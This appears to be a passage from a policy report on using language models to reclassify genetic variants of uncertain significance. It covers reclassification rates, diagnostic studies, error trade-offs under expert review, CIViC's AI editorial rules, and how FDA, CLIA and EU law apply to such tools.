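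Laboratories can classify a variant differently without any of them making a serious mistake. One may call a variant likely pathogenic at 6 points while another reaches only 5 because it has not seen a case report. In the pilot of the draft standard, laboratories that received the same evidence usually agreed on whether a variant was pathogenic, uncertain or benign, which suggests that differences in the evidence cause much of the disagreement. Language models could help if they gave every laboratory the same papers without also spreading the same misreadings.

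Individual curators make many errors when they work without a model. In the studies described earlier, reviewers sided with the Evidence Aggregator in half of its persistent disagreements with human curators, and unaided analysts in the ClinGeX trial seldom fully matched an expert panel's answer.

### How often a VUS changes class

The largest recent count comes from four American laboratories. In *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS*, Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues (2024) followed 151,368 variants of all classes, mostly between 2016 and 2023. Of these, 96.7% kept their classification. Only 2.6% of VUS moved out of that category. Variants that changed were 4.3 times more likely to move towards benign than towards pathogenic.

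Classifications appear this stable largely because laboratories rarely re-evaluate them. The two laboratories that kept a full history, Labcorp and Quest Diagnostics, had evaluated the vast majority of their variants only once. Among variants evaluated at least twice, 12.3% changed class at Labcorp and 25.2% at Quest. Laboratories probably reassess a variant when a new patient or paper turns up, so these rates would be lower for a random sample of the backlog, but they are still many times higher than 2.6%.

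All four laboratories also divide their VUS into high, middle and low, much as the draft standard does. The groups behave very differently:

| Starting class | Moves towards benign for each move towards pathogenic |
|---|---|
| VUS-high | 1.4 |
| VUS-mid | 6.0 |
| VUS-low | 9.0 |

VUS-high variants were the most likely to change, at 10.2%, although they made up only 4% of current classifications. No VUS-low variant became pathogenic or likely pathogenic. A model focused on VUS-high variants would therefore have far fewer to search and a much better chance of finding ones that should be upgraded.

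Reclassification also takes years. *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry* followed 1,034 VUS in people at risk of breast cancer, and laboratories had reclassified 203 of them (20%) by December 2023. After adjustment, only the year of the test was clearly associated with reclassification. The odds were 19% lower for each later year, so a VUS from a test five years older had nearly three times the odds of having been reclassified.

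Even when a laboratory changes a classification, the patient may not hear about it. *Imprecision medicine* (2025) examined the records of 5,158 adults at two academic medical centres and found that at least 1.6% of the classifications in use were out of date compared with ClinVar. In 26 instances, the testing laboratory had updated ClinVar but nobody had told the patient. Using a model to classify variants faster would not have helped those patients, because the new classifications already existed.

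### What reading more papers can and cannot recover

Some VUS are uncertain because nobody has read the right paper, and others because the evidence does not exist yet. A language model can help only with the first kind. *Improvement of variant reclassification in genetic neurodevelopmental conditions* gives an idea of the proportions, because it lists why 89 VUS moved up to pathogenic or likely pathogenic:

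| Main reason for the upgrade | Variants |
|---|---|
| Tests of both parents showed that the mutation was new | 29 |
| Researchers had since linked the gene to a disease | 18 |
| The study's own database had several patients with the variant | 16 |
| Other patients appeared in the literature or ClinVar | 6 |
| Published laboratory experiments | 3 |

Other reasons, such as updated prediction software, account for the rest. Published cases and experiments explain only 9 of the 89 upgrades (10%). Adding the newly linked genes, which a model could also find in the literature, raises this to 27 (30%). The most common reason was a test of the parents, which reading the literature cannot replace.

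Laboratory work can settle the classification of other variants. *Partially functional hypomorphic missense variants in BRCA2 are reduced penetrance pathogenic variants* examines variants that leave the protein partly working, including 42 that ClinVar submitters had consistently classified as VUS. The new data allowed 18 of these to be reclassified as likely benign or likely pathogenic, while the other 24 remained VUS.

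### What delay costs patients

*AI in Variant Analysis* (2026), a review that favours wider use of AI, puts the average time to a genetic diagnosis in high-income countries at 4 to 19 years, and the avoidable costs at $86,000 to $516,000 per patient. Curation is responsible for only part of this, because many patients wait years before a doctor suspects a genetic disease. A model that reads papers can't shorten that wait.

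The harms that do come from curation are harder to count. A patient whose harmful variant stays a VUS may miss a targeted treatment or extra screening, and relatives can't find out whether they share the risk. The review also warns that patients and non-specialist doctors misread a VUS as either an all-clear or a diagnosis.

These harms affect some groups of patients more than others. *Imprecision medicine* found that the number of VUS for each pathogenic or likely pathogenic result varied more than 14-fold with the reason for testing and 3-fold with patients' self-reported race. If a model resolved more VUS in well-studied populations because more papers cover them, it could widen the racial gap.

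### New diagnoses in old cases

The best evidence that language models can recover missed diagnoses is a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2026 by researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI. They gave OpenAI's o3 Deep Research model 376 cases that specialists had analysed without success (OpenAI, *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children*, 2026). For each case, the model received standardised descriptions of the symptoms, a filtered list of variants with their ClinVar classifications, and usually data from both parents. It had to propose the most plausible genetic explanation and justify it.

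At least two members of the team reviewed each candidate. A finding counted as a diagnosis only if the variant was pathogenic or likely pathogenic under the ACMG/AMP criteria, a certified clinical laboratory had confirmed it, and the clinical team had returned the result to the family. Eighteen cases passed, or 4.8%:

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 |
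| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 |
| Sudden unexpected death in children | 200 | 2 |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 |

One of the neuromuscular patients, Kyra, first showed muscle weakness at 9 and received her diagnosis just before she turned 28. In a psychosis case, the model used a run of poor-quality readings and the child's symptoms to infer that a piece of chromosome 22 was missing, although the deletion was not in the variant list. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion.

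Seven of the 18 diagnoses were "rediscoveries" that other clinicians had already made but that were missing from the records the team reviewed. The other 11 (2.9%) were new to everyone. The rediscoveries are still useful evidence that the model found answers physicians had reached independently. They also show that part of the delay came from scattered records. In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

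The researchers did not measure false leads, time or cost, so the study doesn't show how much work the model's wrong suggestions caused. If the model offered one explanation for every case, reviewers would have dismissed about 20 for each diagnosis. The reviewers also saw the model's confidence scores, which could have influenced them. The study did not test whether specialists would have found the same answers if they had reopened the same files without the model. OpenAI notes that similar reanalysis studies also report single-digit gains in heavily reviewed cases.

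The design matters more for safety than the 4.8%. The model's suggestion could not reach a family until experts had judged the evidence and a clinical laboratory had confirmed the variant. Laboratory confirmation shows only that the patient has the variant, so the expert reviewers were still the main protection against a misread paper.

### ClinVar-BERT and the order of review

ClinVar-BERT suggests which VUS experts should review first, without reclassifying them. *From Text to Translation*, by Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind AutoPM3), starts from the written summaries that laboratories attach to their ClinVar entries. More than 16% of people carry a rare protein-changing variant in one of nine genes linked to inherited cancer and high cholesterol, about 18 times as many as carry one that laboratories already classify as pathogenic. The order of review matters because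 most of these variants are probably harmless, but some carry a substantial risk.

ClinVar-BERT, adapted from BioBERT, is a small language model that classifies text rather than generating it. Its developers processed more than 2.4 million summaries and removed sentences that revealed the classification, such as "this alteration is interpreted as a disease-causing mutation". They trained the model on the remaining text, then used it to sort VUS by how similar their summaries were to those of pathogenic or benign variants.

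The model's results were compared with large laboratory experiments on variants in five genes. The model separated variants that damaged the protein from those that left it working with an AUC of 0.927. That figure leaves out variants with intermediate effects, which made up nearly half of the range. When the model sorted all the variants into three groups, it was right only 48% of the time, and it could barely tell uncertain variants from benign ones (AUC 0.547). It is accurate enough to help compile a reading list, but far too inaccurate to use for diagnosis.

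Li and colleagues also found that earlier versions had learned to recognise laboratories' standard templates instead of the evidence, so they filtered the text heavily. A deeper limit is that ClinVar-BERT reads summaries rather than papers, so it cannot detect when a curator has missed or misread a paper. *Genome Medicine* published the work in May 2026, and BWH Genetics' *Cassa Lab Publishes New AI Study in Genome Medicine* (2026) still presents the model as a way to choose variants for expert re-review.

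### VarSome's claim to resolve 64% of VUS

VarSome's makers claim far more. In a poster, Kitsoulis and colleagues report that its automated classifier moved 1,446,362 of the 2,257,292 VUS (64%) into another class. Excluding genes with a ClinGen expert panel left 1,308,352 reclassified variants. About 96.5% of these became benign or likely benign, and 44,692 became pathogenic or likely pathogenic. The classifier combines more than 150 databases with literature and users' contributions, so these results are not mainly a test of a language model.

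The poster reports how many variants changed class but not how many of those changes were correct. Any program can reduce the number of VUS by requiring less evidence. "Likely benign" needs only −1 point on the scale described earlier, so most of the reported reduction could rest on very little evidence. For example, if 0.5% of the 1.26 million downgrades were wrong, about 6,300 harmful variants would be classified as harmless.

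The upgrades have a different weakness, in that nearly 12.5% of them depended on PP5, the code that counts another source's pathogenic classification as evidence. In about 80% of those cases, the source was the Leiden Open Variation Database, which collects submissions as ClinVar does. Relying on another source's classification can bring in real patient data that ClinVar lacks, and Kitsoulis and colleagues give two examples, but it can also repeat an old mistake.

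Automated tools disagree wildly about which way VUS should move. *A machine learning framework for predictive interpretation of variants of uncertain significance* applied another classifier to 40,894 VUS in hereditary cancer genes and moved 47.4% to pathogenic or likely pathogenic and 21.9% to benign. Among the variants that each method reclassified, the share that went up was:

- 3.5% for VarSome
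- about 19% for the four laboratories that Bennett and colleagues studied
- 68% for the hereditary cancer classifier

The three cover different genes, and patients who have cancer tests may carry more harmful variants than average. But this is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference, especially since laboratories' own records for cancer genes also show far more downgrades than upgrades.

Several tests would show whether VarSome's figure is reliable. The company could run the classifier on an older version of ClinVar, such as the one from 2020, using only the data available then, and count how many of its changes expert panels later made too. It could also turn off PP5 and report which changes remain. Outside experts could review a random sample of the changes without seeing VarSome's classifications. If they checked 300 upgrades and found no errors, the true error rate would probably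 be below 1%. The excluded genes would also be useful, because they have expert panel classifications to compare against. *Reinterpretation of Conflicting ClinVar BRCA1 Missense Variants Using VarSome and CanVIG-UK* similarly compares VarSome with British gene-specific rules on 450 variants, each with 2 to 15 submitters who disagreed on its classification.

### An illustration with 10,000 VUS

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a laboratory has 10,000 old VUS and that the published evidence would justify upgrading 500 of them to likely pathogenic. A model finds 90% of those 500 (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the other 9,500 unchanged (its specificity). It proposes 925 upgrades, of which 450 are right and 475 are wrong.

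| Approach | Correct upgrades | False upgrades | Left unresolved | Share of upgrades that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 | 500 | None made |
| Model alone | 450 | 475 | 50 | 49% |
| Experts catch 95% of false upgrades | 450 | 24 | 50 | 95% |
| Experts catch 70% of false upgrades | 450 | 143 | 50 | 76% |

The model looks accurate on both measures, yet half of its unreviewed upgrades are wrong, because variants that don't deserve an upgrade outnumber those that do by 19 to 1. "Likely pathogenic" is supposed to mean at least 90% certainty, and for the whole batch to meet that standard, the expert reviewers must catch about 89% of the false upgrades. If over-reliance on the model cuts their catch rate to 70%, only about three-quarters of the "likely pathogenic" reports the laboratory issues from the batch will be correct.

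The assumptions favor the model. In Bennett and colleagues' data, between 12% and 25% of re-evaluated variants changed class, and about a fifth of those changes were upgrades. This suggests that 2% to 5% of reassessed variants should be upgraded, some of them only to a higher grade of VUS. At 2%, the model would propose 180 correct upgrades and 490 false ones, and even if experts caught 95% of the errors, only 88% of the remaining upgrades would be correct. A specificity of 95% is also optimistic. AIVA, the commercial agent described earlier, classified about one in six of ClinGen's VUS as pathogenic. If all of those were errors, the same rate here would produce nearly 1,600 false upgrades. Experts who caught 70% of them would leave about 475, as many as a model with 95% specificity would produce without review.

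However, the laboratory could do even less alone than the illustration suggests. Checking the 925 proposals takes about 460 hours at 30 minutes per variant. If the experts spent those hours on 925 VUS chosen at random, they would come across only about 46 that deserved an upgrade, compared with 450 on the model's list.

### Delay against false certainty

The argument for using models is based on that difference. Doing nothing leaves 500 people or families without an answer that is already in the literature, and the laboratory is unlikely to see the harm. Human curators already make errors, so it would be inconsistent to demand perfection from a model while accepting the present backlog. For some diseases, delay causes irreversible harm. An infant with a failing immune system may die before a panel meets, and a muscle disease keeps progressing while the variant that causes it remains a VUS.

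The opposing argument is that a VUS at least gives the doctor a reason to keep looking. A false "likely pathogenic" can stop the search for the real cause, lead to surgery or a defibrillator, and cause a whole family to be tested for the wrong variant, as recorded cases of misclassification show. Other laboratories can also copy it and use it as evidence that further variants are pathogenic. A laboratory can easily upgrade an uncertain classification when better evidence arrives, but to correct a false one it has to trace every copy.

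People who disagree about this are partly disagreeing about how much worse a false upgrade is than an unresolved variant. If it is *k* times worse, using the model beats doing nothing when:

correct upgrades > k × false upgrades

Without expert review, the model is worth using only if *k* is below about 0.9, meaning that a false diagnosis is less harmful than a missed one. Few geneticists would accept that for a gene whose carriers may have organs removed. If experts catch 95% of the false upgrades, the model is worth using unless a false diagnosis is more than 19 times as harmful as a missed one. If they catch 70%, that limit falls to about 3 times. Whether the model is worth using can therefore depend on the reviewers' catch rate, which nobody has measured for curation.

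*k* also differs between genes. It is low where the treatment is safe and the disease is severe, or where a simple enzyme test can confirm the result before anyone acts. It is high where the result leads to surgery in a healthy person. A laboratory that sets one threshold for every gene will be too cautious with some and not cautious enough with others.

### Which job the model gets

Without the model, usually nobody would read the literature on an old VUS, whereas a curator would read the papers on a new patient's variant. A model with the same error rate in both cases can therefore improve the handling of old VUS but make the classification of new patients' variants worse.

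Choosing which old VUS to review is the safest use of the model. A wrong choice wastes perhaps half an hour, and a harmful variant that the model ranks too low remains a VUS. The laboratory can keep most of the benefit in the illustration by giving its experts the 925 names without the model's argument, so that they have to read the evidence themselves. This should reduce over-reliance on the model. The ranking becomes dangerous only if the laboratory treats a low rank as a reason never to review a variant, or as evidence that it is benign.

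Suggesting explanations for unsolved patients is riskier but still compares well with leaving the case closed, provided that experts read the evidence before the family hears anything. A doctor can often check a suggestion, for instance by testing the parents or measuring an enzyme. A laboratory that reclassifies thousands of variants from a database can't easily do this, because it isn't seeing the patients.

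A false downgrade is the hardest error to notice, because the variant often disappears from the report. Downgrades look like an easy gain because most VUS that change move towards benign, and the four laboratories' experience supports this for VUS-low variants. Bennett and colleagues suggest that laboratories could report VUS-low variants less prominently or leave them out. Reporting one less prominently is safer than having a model declare it benign, because the laboratory can still find it when new evidence appears.

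The illustration's only clear result is that letting a model upgrade variants without expert review is worse than leaving the backlog. Upgrading with review can be better than the backlog, but only if the experts catch nearly nine in ten false upgrades. The doctors in the CORA study fell far short of that, so a laboratory should measure its own curators' catch rate before it lets a model's proposals reach patients' reports.

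## Rules on who may decide and who is answerable

Rules on AI in genetics mostly set out who is responsible for a classification. They rarely specify how well that person must check a model's work, and no database, society or regulator appears to have set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

### CIViC's policy

The most detailed public policy comes from CIViC, an open database in which contributors record what variants mean for patients with cancer. Most entries concern treatment and outlook rather than inherited disease, but the work is similar. A curator reads a paper, writes a short evidence summary and fills in structured fields, and an editor reviews the entry. Version 1.0 of CIViC's *AI Editorial Policies*, from December 2025, has these main rules:

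| Use of AI | Allowed? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and wording | Yes | The curator checks that the meaning has not changed |
| Drafting a summary of a paper | Yes | The curator reads the paper first, checks every point against it and substantially edits the draft |
| Suggesting search terms or papers, or translating | Yes | The curator finds and reads the actual papers |
| Formatting references or suggesting standard terms | Yes | The curator checks the output and tests bulk changes on a sample |
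| Flagging doubtful entries | Yes, for editors | A human editor makes the final decision |
| Writing a whole submission | No | |
| Deciding what a variant means | No | |
| Submitting entries in bulk | No | The CIViC team can approve exceptions in a controlled setting |
| Analysing confidential or unpublished data | No | |

CIViC illustrates the rules with hypothetical cases. In the acceptable case, a curator reads a paper on a *BRAF* variant and a cancer drug, then asks Google's NotebookLM for a summary. The curator corrects some patient numbers, tones down an overconfident statement and rewrites most of the text. In the unacceptable case, a newcomer asks ChatGPT what a *TP53* variant does and gets a plausible answer with invented references. The newcomer then finds a real paper that mentions the variant, attaches it to ChatGPT's text and guesses the remaining fields. Software that only checked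 whether the cited paper exists would accept this entry.

The most useful rule is to read the paper first. It has much the same benefit as the "commit then compare" method described earlier and takes as much time, although CIViC's curators do not have to record a judgement before they see the draft.

The rules on searching are weaker. Curators may ask a model for relevant papers as long as they check that the papers exist and still do a standard literature review. Catching papers the model misses therefore depends entirely on how thorough that review is.

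If an editor suspects unchecked AI text, the contributor has to show that the content comes from real sources. CIViC rejects or reverts entries that break the rules but lets the contributor resubmit, and it can suspend people for repeated or serious violations. Editors may use software to detect AI writing, which CIViC admits is not foolproof. Even reliable detection would not show whether a paper was misread, and a curator who rewrites a wrong summary in a natural style can remove the signs of AI writing without correcting the error.

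### Tracing errors without a declaration

CIViC does not yet require contributors to declare AI use when they submit an entry, but they may not conceal heavy use and should be open about it if an editor asks. The curator in the *BRAF* example "might" mention NotebookLM in a comment. The policy itself carries a note that AI produced the first draft.

Disclosing the use of a model matters most when someone discovers a fault in the model after many people have used it. Suppose contributors add 1,000 entries to CIViC in a year and draft 300 of them with the same model, but disclose this for only 90. If the model later turns out to misread a common type of table, CIViC can find the 90 at once, but the other 210 are among 910 unmarked entries. At half an hour each, rechecking all 910 would take 455 hours, compared with 105 hours for the 210 alone. Asking contributors would help only if they could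 still be reached and remembered which model they had used.

The present rule also gives contributors a reason not to disclose that they used AI. CIViC explains that disclosure allows editors to look more closely, so a curator who mentions AI can expect a slower review than one who doesn't. Requiring everyone to declare AI use would remove this disadvantage.

CIViC says it may introduce an "AI assistance used" tick box, but that would not be enough. The box wouldn't distinguish a curator who used a model only to correct punctuation from one who never opened the paper, and if nearly everyone ticked it, editors would soon ignore it. To trace an error, CIViC would need to know at least which model the curator used, when, and for which part of the entry.

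### ClinGen, ClinVar, GenCC and PanelApp

It is unclear whether the main databases for inherited disease (ClinGen, ClinVar, GenCC and PanelApp) have written equivalent rules. They may have unpublicised guidance, or may be relying on their general procedures. Genomics England and outside reviewers use PanelApp to rate the genes on test panels, so a misread paper there could affect which genes the UK's National Health Service tests.

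ClinVar and GenCC would find it hard to enforce a rule like CIViC's. CIViC's rule works, as far as it does, because its editors examine each summary before publication, whereas ClinVar and GenCC collect conclusions from other organisations. ClinVar could still ask submitters to declare whether a model extracted the evidence. It would have to rely on laboratories to answer honestly, as it already does for everything else in a record.

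ClinGen is in a better position because it writes the procedures its panels follow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides the best public description of the human checks in those procedures.

### What the FDA recognised

In December 2018 the FDA recognised ClinGen's expert-panel classifications as "valid scientific evidence". A company seeking approval for a genetic test can cite them to show that a variant causes disease. The recognition covers inherited variants that are very likely to cause disease in people who carry them. The FDA examined three panels (for heart-muscle disease, RASopathies and the *PAH* gene) and concluded that the same procedures would work for other panels.

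FDA's *Genetic Database Recognition Decision Summary for ClinGen Expert Curated Human Variant Data* describes the process in detail:

1. A trained biocurator reads the published cases and experiments and enters the evidence by hand.
2. The biocurator decides which codes apply and writes a statement for each. Software then calculates a provisional class.
3. Two experts, each blinded, review the result. If two biocurators worked independently, it goes to the full panel instead.
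4. The full panel must also discuss the variant if the experts disagree, doubt a code, or need help with the strength of a laboratory study.
5. The panel approves the class by consensus or at least a majority vote.

New biocurators work alongside an experienced colleague until the panel judges them proficient and records that judgment. A researcher should not be the main judge of a classification that rests largely on their own data. Curators note the ClinVar record numbers of any cases they use, to avoid counting a case twice.

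The 2018 summary doesn't mention language models, so it leaves open whether a panel could let a model do the first step. The FDA approved procedures rather than individual classifications, and those procedures assume that a trained person has read the papers. A model that only suggested papers to a biocurator would fit easily within them. If a model extracted the evidence and the biocurator approved it, the panel could still have two reviewers and a vote, but the FDA would not have assessed the extraction step, on which all the later steps depend.

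Two reviewers also provide less protection if both work from the same summary, just as two laboratories do if they share a model. If each reviewer misses 30% of the model's errors, both will miss 9% of them when their misses are independent, but about 20% when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Blinding the reviewers to each other's opinions doesn't prevent this, since they can still share a source.

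Regular re-evaluation would also miss some errors. Panels re-examine likely pathogenic variants and VUS every two years, but likely benign ones only when new population data come out. The FDA's summary gives no schedule for pathogenic ones. A misreading that pushed a variant to likely benign could therefore last longer than one that left it a VUS. Under the other safeguard, a panel must contact a laboratory within three months if the laboratory submits a conflicting classification to ClinVar and the difference matters medically. But this works only if another laboratory has read the paper correctly.

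### What the professional societies have said

The US genetic counsellors' society (NSGC, 2026) has the clearest position on responsibility. Its members "retain responsibility when using AI tools", which includes disclosing that they used AI, checking its accuracy and validating clinical interpretations. This goes further than CIViC on disclosure. The statement is only three paragraphs long, and it does not specify whom a counsellor should tell (the patient, the laboratory or the next curator) or what counts as checking.

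The two societies behind the 2015 standard have published less. In February 2026, ACMG's list of documents in preparation, *Points to Consider Statements*, included none on AI. The list does include standards for how journals name variants, which ACMG is writing with several partners. Many journals don't follow the accepted notation, and consistent names would make it easier for curators and models to match a variant to a paper.

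The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) lists no position on AI among its public statements and letters from 2024 to November 2026. Only letters about payment have AI as a keyword. The comments on laboratory regulation that AMP sent to the government in September 2026 may cover the subject. It is also unclear whether the European Society of Human Genetics has taken a position on language models in curation.

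General laboratory medicine societies have been more active. In February 2026, ADLM (2026), which represents laboratory professionals, called on Congress and federal agencies to mention AI explicitly in the laboratory rules and to gather experts to agree on standards for validating it. That month, the College of American Pathologists told the US health department that it wants the FDA to review AI devices and the laboratory regulator to oversee their use. Neither proposal is specific to genetics, but validation standards are needed because laboratories have no agreed method for testing a model on their own papers.

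### The National Academies workshop

The US National Academies held a workshop on AI in genomics on 28 October 2025. The summary, *Exploring Applications of AI in Genomics and Precision Health* (2026), records the views of individual speakers, not a consensus.

Mark Kiel, co-founder of Genomenon, described how the company divides this work between software and people. Software and language models index the genetic literature and map how variants, diseases and treatments are related. A team of about 100 genetic experts then curates the variant data. Kiel argued that computation provides scale and sensitivity, while people are needed for specificity and accuracy. This fits the results of CGBench, in which models found many relevant codes but accepted too many that curators had rejected. Kiel has an interest in the argument because Genomenon sells the curated data, but the company also has a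 commercial reason to keep the experts only if they are worth their cost.

Murugan, who presented the Baylor study, told the workshop that geneticists liked the detailed reasoning the larger models gave for their answers. Their approval is encouraging for adoption, but it isn't evidence that the models are safe. Nephi Walton, a geneticist at Wake Forest University, warned that models can be convincing enough to make clinicians doubt their own knowledge. He also pointed out that models may favour a claim because it appears often in the literature, even if a newer, less common one is more accurate. A disputed variant with many old papers is an obvious example of where this could happen.

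Walton suggested that models need a period of supervised work in the field, like a doctor's residency. He also asked whether a model should have to make no errors or only fewer than people do, which regulators have not settled. ClinGen's training, as FDA describes it, is a partial precedent because new biocurators must show proficiency before working alone. A panel could test a model on the same practice variants, but the result might not hold if the vendor later changed the model.

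Tina Hernandez-Boussard of Stanford said the FDA's framework suits devices and drugs whose output stays the same, but a language model's output keeps changing. She called designs that keep a person involved "critical" where AI influences clinical decisions. Cora Han of the University of California's health system wanted organisations to keep monitoring models after the first validation and to measure whether the models improve patients' outcomes.

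Han also mentioned a California law that requires health providers to include a disclaimer when generative AI writes a message to a patient about clinical matters. The law exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. CIViC's approach is similar, in that human review removes the need to tell the reader about the AI. This is reasonable if the reviewer catches the errors, but otherwise the patient loses the warning and gains little from the review.

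### US law

US laboratories work under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). ACMG's statement *Regulation Laboratory Developed Tests* (2025) explains that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services has been their main regulator for more than three decades. CLIA applies to laboratories, not software. A laboratory must establish the accuracy and precision of any test it develops, and its director is responsible for the quality of the results. The laboratory is therefore still answerable for a report if a curator relies on a model's wrong summary. But CLIA does not specifically require laboratories to test a tool that reads papers.

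The FDA tried to add a second layer of oversight. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have treated tests that laboratories develop for their own use, which include most genetic tests, as medical devices. On 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down on the grounds that such tests are professional services, and the FDA withdrew it that September. AMP, one of the groups that sued, repeated its view that the FDA has no authority over these tests in a letter on billing codes for algorithms, which its website lists under January 2026.

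The ruling also limits the practical effect of the FDA's recognition of ClinGen. Recognition formally matters when a company submits a test to the FDA, and most laboratories that use ClinGen's classifications never submit one. They follow ClinGen's panels because the profession trusts the panels. If ClinGen let models extract its evidence, the FDA would have little direct influence over how those laboratories used the results.

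CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are considering changes to CLIA. On 16 July 2026 they published a request for information, with comments due by 14 September. They asked about AI used with DNA sequencing, how laboratories verify their software, and whether CLIA should cover automation, according to the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026). They also asked about facilities that interpret data without handling a specimen. CLIA defines a laboratory by its examination of material from the human body, so a company that receives only a list of variants and returns classifications may fall outside that definition.

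CMS's request for input on the CLIA regulations "does not change any requirement today" (the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King's *The Future of Lab Compliance*, 2026). It also covers how laboratories validate the tests they develop, the subject of the failed FDA rule (the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations*, 2026). In response, the College of American Pathologists urged CMS to protect quality and patients without adding unnecessary burdens (*CLIA's future is on the table. See our recommendations*, 2026). Any new requirement would still need a proposed rule and another round of comments, so it is probably years away.

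The FDA does regulate some software that supports medical decisions. Under a law from 2016, such software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic device, or a similar pattern.
- It displays or analyses medical information, which can include published studies.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
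- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and is not meant to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026 and became more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation. A tool that summarises papers and links each finding to its source has a good case for exemption. A tool that also processes a patient's raw sequencing data would have trouble meeting the first condition. A tool used by biocurators could have trouble meeting the third, because not all biocurators are licensed health professionals.

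A tool can meet the fourth condition by showing its sources, even if nobody opens them, because the condition concerns what the user is able to do. In the CORA study, doctors were much more likely to abandon a right answer for CORA's wrong one when a citation seemed to support it. Showing sources can therefore help a tool avoid regulation while also making its mistakes more persuasive.

### EU law

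The EU's regulation on diagnostics has applied since May 2022. It covers software that its maker intends to provide information from a patient's specimen, such as whether the patient has or is predisposed to a disease. Human genetic tests belong to class C, the second-highest of four risk classes. A commercial product in this class needs an assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body, although products already on the market under the older rules have extra time to get one.

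Hospitals and other health institutions can make and use their own tests and software without that assessment if they meet conditions on quality, documentation and need. A hospital laboratory that builds its own curation tool around a language model could use this exemption but could not sell the tool.

Under EU guidance on medical software, software does not count as a medical device if it only stores, transmits or retrieves information, or if it isn't meant to benefit individual patients. The guidance's example of the latter is software that provides scientific literature. A general tool for summarising papers would therefore not count as a medical device, but one that selects and weighs evidence about a particular patient's variant might. Much depends on the purpose the maker states, so makers have a reason to describe a tool modestly even if they expect laboratories to rely on it.

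The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including technical documentation, automatic logs, accuracy tests and human oversight. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, *The National Law Review* reported that month. The first date applies to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, which do not include variant curation. The second applies to AI in products that already need a safety assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body, and would cover commercial diagnostic software. It would probably not cover software that a hospital makes for its own use, because no notified body assesses it. The European Commission has also proposed loosening the rules for medical devices and diagnostics, so the duties could change before 2028.

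The AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that overseers can remain aware of this risk. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules are better than simply requiring a human overseer, but they don't specify how many errors the overseer should catch. Organisations that use the systems must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be long enough for a credit decision, but the heart-muscle misclassifications took about a decade to come to light.

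### Whether a tool that only summarises papers is covered

Most tools that only summarise papers probably avoid direct regulation on both sides of the Atlantic. The answers in this table are likely readings of the law, and regulators or courts could decide otherwise:

| Tool | FDA device rules | CLIA | EU diagnostics regulation | AI Act's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general chatbot that a curator uses for a public database | No | No | No | No |
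| A commercial tool that summarises papers on a named variant | Probably exempt if users can check the sources | Only through the laboratory that uses it | Depends on its stated purpose | Only if it needs a notified body |
| A commercial tool that proposes a class for a patient's variant | Possibly | Only through the laboratory that uses it | Probably | Probably, from August 2028 |
| A tool that a hospital laboratory builds for itself | Unclear after the 2025 ruling | Through the laboratory | Exempt from outside assessment, with conditions | Probably not |

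Panels that work for public databases (the first row) are the least regulated and could have the widest effect. They don't report on individual patients, so the laws on tests and devices barely apply to them. Yet their classifications can override those of individual laboratories in ClinVar and appear in reports around the world. The law mostly covers the testing of a patient's specimen, but a misread paper enters the process before that and affects many patients at once.

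Regulating these tools by task would make more sense than regulating them by product, with lighter rules for finding papers and stricter ones for grading the evidence in them. A tool that grades evidence reads what has been published on a particular variant and suggests how strong it is, which a textbook does not do. There is also a case for leaving the tools unregulated. Curators already use search engines and textbooks, which also contain mistakes and which nobody licenses, and strict rules on summarising tools could push curators towards general chatbots, which no one has designed or tested for the work.

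### "A human makes the final decision"

For CIViC and NSGC, and in the FDA's account of ClinGen, a person decides and is responsible for the decision. A patient or another laboratory therefore knows whom to ask about a classification, and a company can't fill a database with unread output and blame the software. The person responsible also has a reason to check the work, because their reputation is at stake.

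But that reason is strong only if people find out about their own mistakes. A curator who approves a wrong summary today may have changed jobs by the time anyone notices, and most errors may never be found. Curators don't learn when to distrust the model from feedback this slow and rare.

The formula also does not measure the quality of the decision. Suppose two laboratories use a model that misreads 10% of papers. Curators at the first read each paper before they see the summary and catch 90% of the misreadings, so 1% of papers end up with a wrong record. Curators at the second read only the summaries and catch 30%, so 7% of papers end up with a wrong record. Both laboratories can truthfully state that a human made every final decision. Experiments in other areas of medicine suggest that the second result is plausible.

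A curator's signature does not show which decisions the curator made. If a model chose 20 papers out of 200, extracted the results and suggested the evidence codes, the curator may have decided only whether to accept the total. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for arrangements like this, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled.

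In a study summarised by NSGC, Benda and colleagues interviewed patients, health professionals and developers and found that accountability was unclear when an AI recommendation caused harm. Clinicians may also face liability for overriding a recommendation, according to NSGC's newsletter *AI/ML in Genomics and Genetic Counseling*. A curator could then have both legal and psychological reasons to agree with the model.

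There is little case law so far. In the *SCN1A* case, the judge treated the weighing of published evidence as a professional judgement and ruled for the laboratory. A laboratory that adopted a model's grade might claim the same protection, but the grade would be harder to defend as a professional judgement if no professional had read the paper. In the EU, a new product liability directive treats software as a product and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by defective software will be able to claim against its maker, so the person who signs the laboratory's report may no longer be the only one answerable. Claimants will still need to show that the software was at fault, which will be difficult if the laboratory kept no record of what the model wrote.

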